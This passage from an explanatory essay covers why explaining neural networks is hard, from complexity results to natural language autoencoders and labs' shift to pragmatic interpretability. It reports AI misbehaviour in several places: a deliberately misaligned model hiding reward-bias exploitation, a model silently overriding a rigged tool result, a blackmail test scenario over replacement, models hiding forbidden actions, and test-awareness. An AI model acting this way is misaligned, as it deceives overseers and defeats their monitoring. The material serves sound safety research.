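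The refutation doesn't show that P equals NP, so the NP-hardness results about explanations still matter. But it does disprove the bound, implied by ETH, that Clique needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for n guests. That bound would have been a reason to think that finding small circuits takes exponential time too. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists Independent Set, the problem of finding guests who are all strangers to each other, among the problems that a faster 3-SAT algorithm also speeds up. Clique is the same problem with acquaintances and strangers swapped.

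Other consequences of ETH may still be true. Fortnow points out that the result adds nothing new for problems such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities, because turning them into 3-SAT formulas adds too many variables. The search for network circuits may have the same difficulty, since a formula for it has to encode the network's arithmetic.

*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) recommends relying on an older and weaker assumption instead of ETH, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. This hypothesis implies that no method solves 3-SAT in about 2 to the power of n^c steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms are far slower than that. The paper shows that many lower bounds based on ETH also hold under this hypothesis with slightly smaller exponents, so problems may still need almost exponential time.

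The results about shallow networks and small circuits depend on FPT ≠ W[1]. The refutation of ETH doesn't disprove this assumption but does weaken the case for it, because ETH implied it and so every reason to believe ETH was also a reason to believe FPT ≠ W[1]. Molter also shows that refuting ETH refutes the related assumption FPT ≠ M[1], where M[1] is a class contained in W[1]. Still, nobody has found a fixed-parameter method for Clique, and Molter now uses FPT ≠ W[1] to recover many of the lower bounds that used to depend on ETH. If FPT ≠ W[1] is false, small circuits might be much easier to find in large networks, even if P ≠ NP.

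### Are trained networks worst cases?

The party network is very different from a language model, and a theorem about the worst case doesn't show that typical cases are hard. For example, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of three threshold units can fit a given set of examples, yet gradient descent trains networks with billions of weights. Finding explanations could also be easier in practice than in the worst case. Nanda and colleagues found the circular method for addition by looking for waves in the weights instead of going through subsets of units. This shortcut worked because of the structure training had produced.

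Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but say the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because existing methods often disagree with one another or find circuits that aren't faithful. They also consider worst-case analysis appropriate while so little is known about the structure of the problems researchers face in practice. This lack of knowledge is a good reason not to assume that a method will work on every network. The failures of existing methods are weaker evidence that trained networks are hard cases, because the methods might be poor.

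Redundancy is one kind of structure that could make an explanation easier to find. If a network contains many small circuits for the same behaviour, a search is more likely to come across one. But these circuits may also be competing explanations, like the 85 circuits that Méloux and colleagues found in a single XOR network, so it can be harder to know whether the search has found the right one.

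People can also create hard cases deliberately. Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, some hidden behaviours may be infeasible to detect even with all the weights.

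## How far have more computation and storage narrowed the gap in practice?

A developer can't replace an explanation of her model with a record of its answer to every possible prompt, because the record would be too large to store. Suppose the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and always picks the most probable next one. There are 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, possible prompts of exactly 20 tokens (about 15 English words). A table of the model's answers would need a row for each prompt, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

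If she had the table anyway and could search it, she could find out whether any 20-token prompt makes the model reveal the password. She still wouldn't know why one prompt works and a similar one doesn't, and the table has no row for a prompt of 21 tokens. Tables small enough to fit on a disk don't explain how a network gets its answers either. Any two networks that correctly add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59 have identical tables of 3,481 answers, so no one can tell from the tables whether either network uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm.

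In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block used a lookup table to argue that sensible behaviour isn't enough for intelligence. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation of up to an hour. Their machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types its next line. It would talk as sensibly as a person, but Block thought it was no more intelligent than a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking.

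The only explanation for any reply from Block's machine is that the line was in its table. That explanation is correct, because the machine only looks up lines. A language model with 7 billion 8-bit weights is far too small to store 10¹⁰⁰ answers, so it must produce most of them by some more compact method. A table of its answers would not show that method.

Smaller records are more useful. Storing one byte for each of Qwen3-32B's 1.6 million neurons on each of 10 billion tokens would take 16 petabytes, which a data centre can hold. Researchers search records like this for the passages that most activate a given neuron. Someone still has to work out what those passages have in common, and laboratories have spent most of their additional computation on that problem.

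### Larger dictionaries of features

The first big investment was in sparse autoencoders with larger dictionaries. In May 2024 Anthropic's researchers trained three of them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Many of the features were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Size of dictionary | Dead features | Working features |
|---|---|---|
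| 1 million | 2% | 1 million |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million |

The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many working features. The reconstructions left up to 35% of the variation in the layer's activity unexplained. Claude could name every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. A concept usually had its own feature only if it came up at least once in about 12 million tokens. By that rule, covering concepts that come up once in a billion tokens would take about a billion working features.

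In June 2024 OpenAI's researchers trained a dictionary of 16 million features on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activity. When they replaced the activity at one layer with the dictionary's reconstruction of it, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of the computation. A model's error falls slowly as training computation grows, so the loss of ability is smaller than it may seem, but it came from replacing the activity at a single layer. The researchers thought a complete dictionary might need billions or trillions of features.

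In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoder features did worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful requests, especially requests unlike the training examples. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* calls the linear probe "the dumbest possible technique". In its example, a researcher averages the activity of three neurons over many texts about cats and gets 0.8, 0 and 0.35. If the neurons' activity on a new text points in the same direction, that text is probably about cats too. Such a probe takes very little computation, but the researcher has to know in advance what to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder can find concepts nobody thought of.

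Researchers are still developing sparse autoencoders. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presents a version that averages activity over a whole turn of a conversation. But sparse autoencoders produce long lists of features that a specialist has to interpret. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives this as a reason for trying to translate activity directly into sentences.

### From activity to sentences

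A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The first, the verbalizer, receives the activity at one token, a list of numbers h, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and turns it back into a list of numbers, ĥ. The pair is trained to reduce the error ‖h − ĥ‖². Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built such pairs for three Claude models (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

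Both parts start as copies of the model under study, with the reconstructor cut off at the layer that supplies the activity. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so the researchers first fine-tune both parts on another Claude model's summaries of texts. Reinforcement learning then makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

A score of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activity, and 1 means a perfect reconstruction. The summaries alone gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8. The score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain required multiplying the steps by about the same factor. For Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion weights, 36 hours of training on 16 specialised chips raised the score from 0.38 to 0.71.

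This training doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The two parts could develop a private code, for example by encoding information in the number of commas. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. But in some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the score kept rising.

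The descriptions helped researchers find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one case the prompt mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian even before that word, and Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". It seemed to be responding as if the user's first language was Russian. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

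In another case, a user asked Claude to do a sum with a software tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. The researchers then traced the influence of individual features and found that some features for "ends with 91" were active while Claude was still reading the question.

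The verbalizer's output also contains made-up details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the output included the name of a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Such errors were common and about as frequent at the end of training as at the beginning, even though reconstruction had improved. Claims about the general subject were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. Deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too inconsistent to identify individual errors.

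A correct description may identify what the activity represents at one point, but an explanation also needs to show how the model combines representations and which algorithm it follows. The method also takes a lot of computation. Describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would produce up to 5 million tokens of text, or about 7,500 pages, so researchers select passages from long conversations.

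### Models trained to be readable

Laboratories can also use the computation earlier, to train a model that is easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. With so few connections, a model is less able to spread one concept over many units.

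The researchers chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still did the task well when they held the rest of the model at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Disabling only the circuit severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

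The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, whether single or double. A second neuron's activity is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark.

A second circuit determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far and compares the result with a threshold. Suppose the signal is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens averages 0.2, and a flat list of the same length, with one, averages 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But two brackets in 20 tokens also average 0.1, so the circuit should classify a long nested list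 as flat.

Gao and colleagues predicted this error from the circuit, and the complete model made it. They could also cause the opposite error by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. Ordinary models of similar ability failed on long lists too. The description therefore gives the method and predicts behaviour on inputs that nobody had tried, as an explanation should.

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Better software could reduce the extra computation, but the researchers doubt that weight-sparse models will ever be as efficient as ordinary ones. They also had trouble keeping the models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

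The researchers also needed about a day of one person's work for each of the three circuits they studied closely, and they had picked circuits that looked simple. In a comment on Leo Gao's post announcing the work, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale, since the circuits for a model's high-level goals presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, as Wolfram's conjecture about irreducible computation would imply.

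The researchers hope to build readable models about as capable as GPT-3 and look for patterns that ordinary models share. They also trained sparse models together with translators that convert activity between each sparse model and an existing ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

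### AI agents as interpreters

A day of human work per circuit is too slow for a model with millions of neurons, so researchers increasingly give the work to AI. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) uses language models to interpret individual weights across all the training text, rather than on one chosen task. Cammarata wants agents to run experiments on neurons at a very large scale. If labelling one neuron pole cost ten cents in computation, labelling all 3.3 million poles of Qwen3-32B would cost about $330,000, which a large company could afford.

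Cammarata argues that mapping the entire network may be easier than finding one part of it, such as the part that produces deception. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers the work important but doesn't accept that it means interpretability will soon be solved.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether agents could find out why a model misbehaves. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training text included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score answers during post-training. One was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. An agent succeeded if it discovered that the model had learned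 about the biases as a documented phenomenon.

Agents with a natural language autoencoder could succeed without any of the training data. Typically, an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activity, and found a mention of known reward-model biases. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text didn't reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

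More data sometimes made the agents worse. Those that could search only the pre-training text did better than those that could search everything, because the second group expected the cause to be in post-training and looked mostly there. The descriptions also depended on the layer used, and at a later layer they often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. The descriptions helped agents find the root cause but didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found.

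### Two laboratories change their priorities

Neel Nanda told Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the most ambitious vision of interpretability was probably dead. Later, in December 2025, Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved over the previous year from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems.

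The post recommends choosing a measurable task on today's models and trying the simplest methods first, such as asking the model, reading its written reasoning or training a probe. It recommends developing more complicated methods only if these fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda's first example was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it suspected a test. Investigating that requires some access to the model's activity, but not a full account of how the model works.

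Anthropic's team had long tried to give such an account by breaking models into understandable components and describing how these interact. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, while methods that turn a model's activity into text were working better. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

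Lindsey also gives reasons for urgency. Developers have relied on reading the reasoning that models write before answering, but newer models do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and Anthropic needs to find out why.

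These decisions suggest that two experienced teams don't expect a complete explanation soon enough to help with current problems, though one may still exist. Critics worry that the new goals will make it harder to find. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that projects will survive because they improve a score, not because they produce understanding. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of the DeepMind post says nobody could have foreseen the uses of Newton's or Darwin's ideas, especially with a ten-year limit.

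### Who understands an explanation written by an AI?

Explaining a network with a natural language autoencoder adds two more networks that nobody understands. The verbalizer is as large as the model it describes. The reconstructor has about two-thirds as many weights as that model if it stops two-thirds of the way through the layers, so the two added networks together have about 1.7 times as many weights as the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer is a black box. Nobody can trace a sentence back to a particular part of the activity, and the verbalizer might add conclusions of its own. Using another network to explain the verbalizer would raise the same problem.

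This regress stops if people can check an explanation without trusting the system that produced it. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. For example, it is easier to check that a circuit works on a given set of inputs than to find such a circuit. The proof checker Lean applies the same rules to every proof, whether a person or a machine wrote it. The researchers needed a clue from the verbalizer to explain the Russian replies, but anyone could then open the training data and see English prompts with foreign-language answers.

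Some claims can't be checked this directly. In one safety test, Claude learns that Kyle, an engineer who plans to replace it, is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail him, and its written reasoning in one run never mentioned a test. But a description of its activity included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", and there is no record of what Claude suspected to check that description against.

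Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked whether such descriptions became more or less common when they should. The descriptions appeared more often in tests than in ordinary use. They tended to become rarer when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, and became more common when the researchers added a pattern of activity associated with being tested. In 10 of 16 sets of tests, the descriptions indicated suspicion in more than 5% of conversations, although Claude never expressed suspicion in seven of those 10 sets. The descriptions indicated suspicion in only two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both sessions were about designing tests.

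This is good evidence that the descriptions as a group reflect something real, but it doesn't show that any single description is true. The method can also miss suspicion that a model states outright. On the blackmail test, Claude wrote that it suspected a test more often than the descriptions indicated suspicion. Part of the reason is that the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each conversation, but even descriptions of tokens right next to such a remark didn't mention the suspicion. If the password model's descriptions never mentioned the password, its developer would therefore have little reason to be reassured. A model may also be unable to put some of its information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour.

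AI systems also do much of the checking. One Claude model judged whether the descriptions' claims were true, and another graded the agents' reports. People can limit this reliance on AI by checking a sample themselves. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested, and agreed with the automatic grader 97% of the time. This is reassuring for similar descriptions, but less so for rare cases missing from the sample or for a model that has learned to mislead its graders.

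A correct explanation may also fail to improve anyone's understanding. If agents labelled every neuron in a large model and each label passed its tests, people would have a reliable reference work that no one had read. Somebody understands each part of an airliner, even though no one understands them all, but the labelled network might have parts that no person had ever looked at. The labels would still be valuable to consult when something went wrong, but nobody would begin to understand the network until they read the labels and saw how its parts worked together.

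Checking an explanation has the smallest advantage over finding one when the claim covers all possible inputs. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that one of the original reasons for interpretability research was to anticipate problems before anyone had seen them. Confirming an agent's explanation on many prompts can't rule out a failure on an untested one. To rule that out, the agent would have to supply a proof that covers every prompt, and researchers have so far produced such proofs only for tiny transformers or for small regions around a single input.
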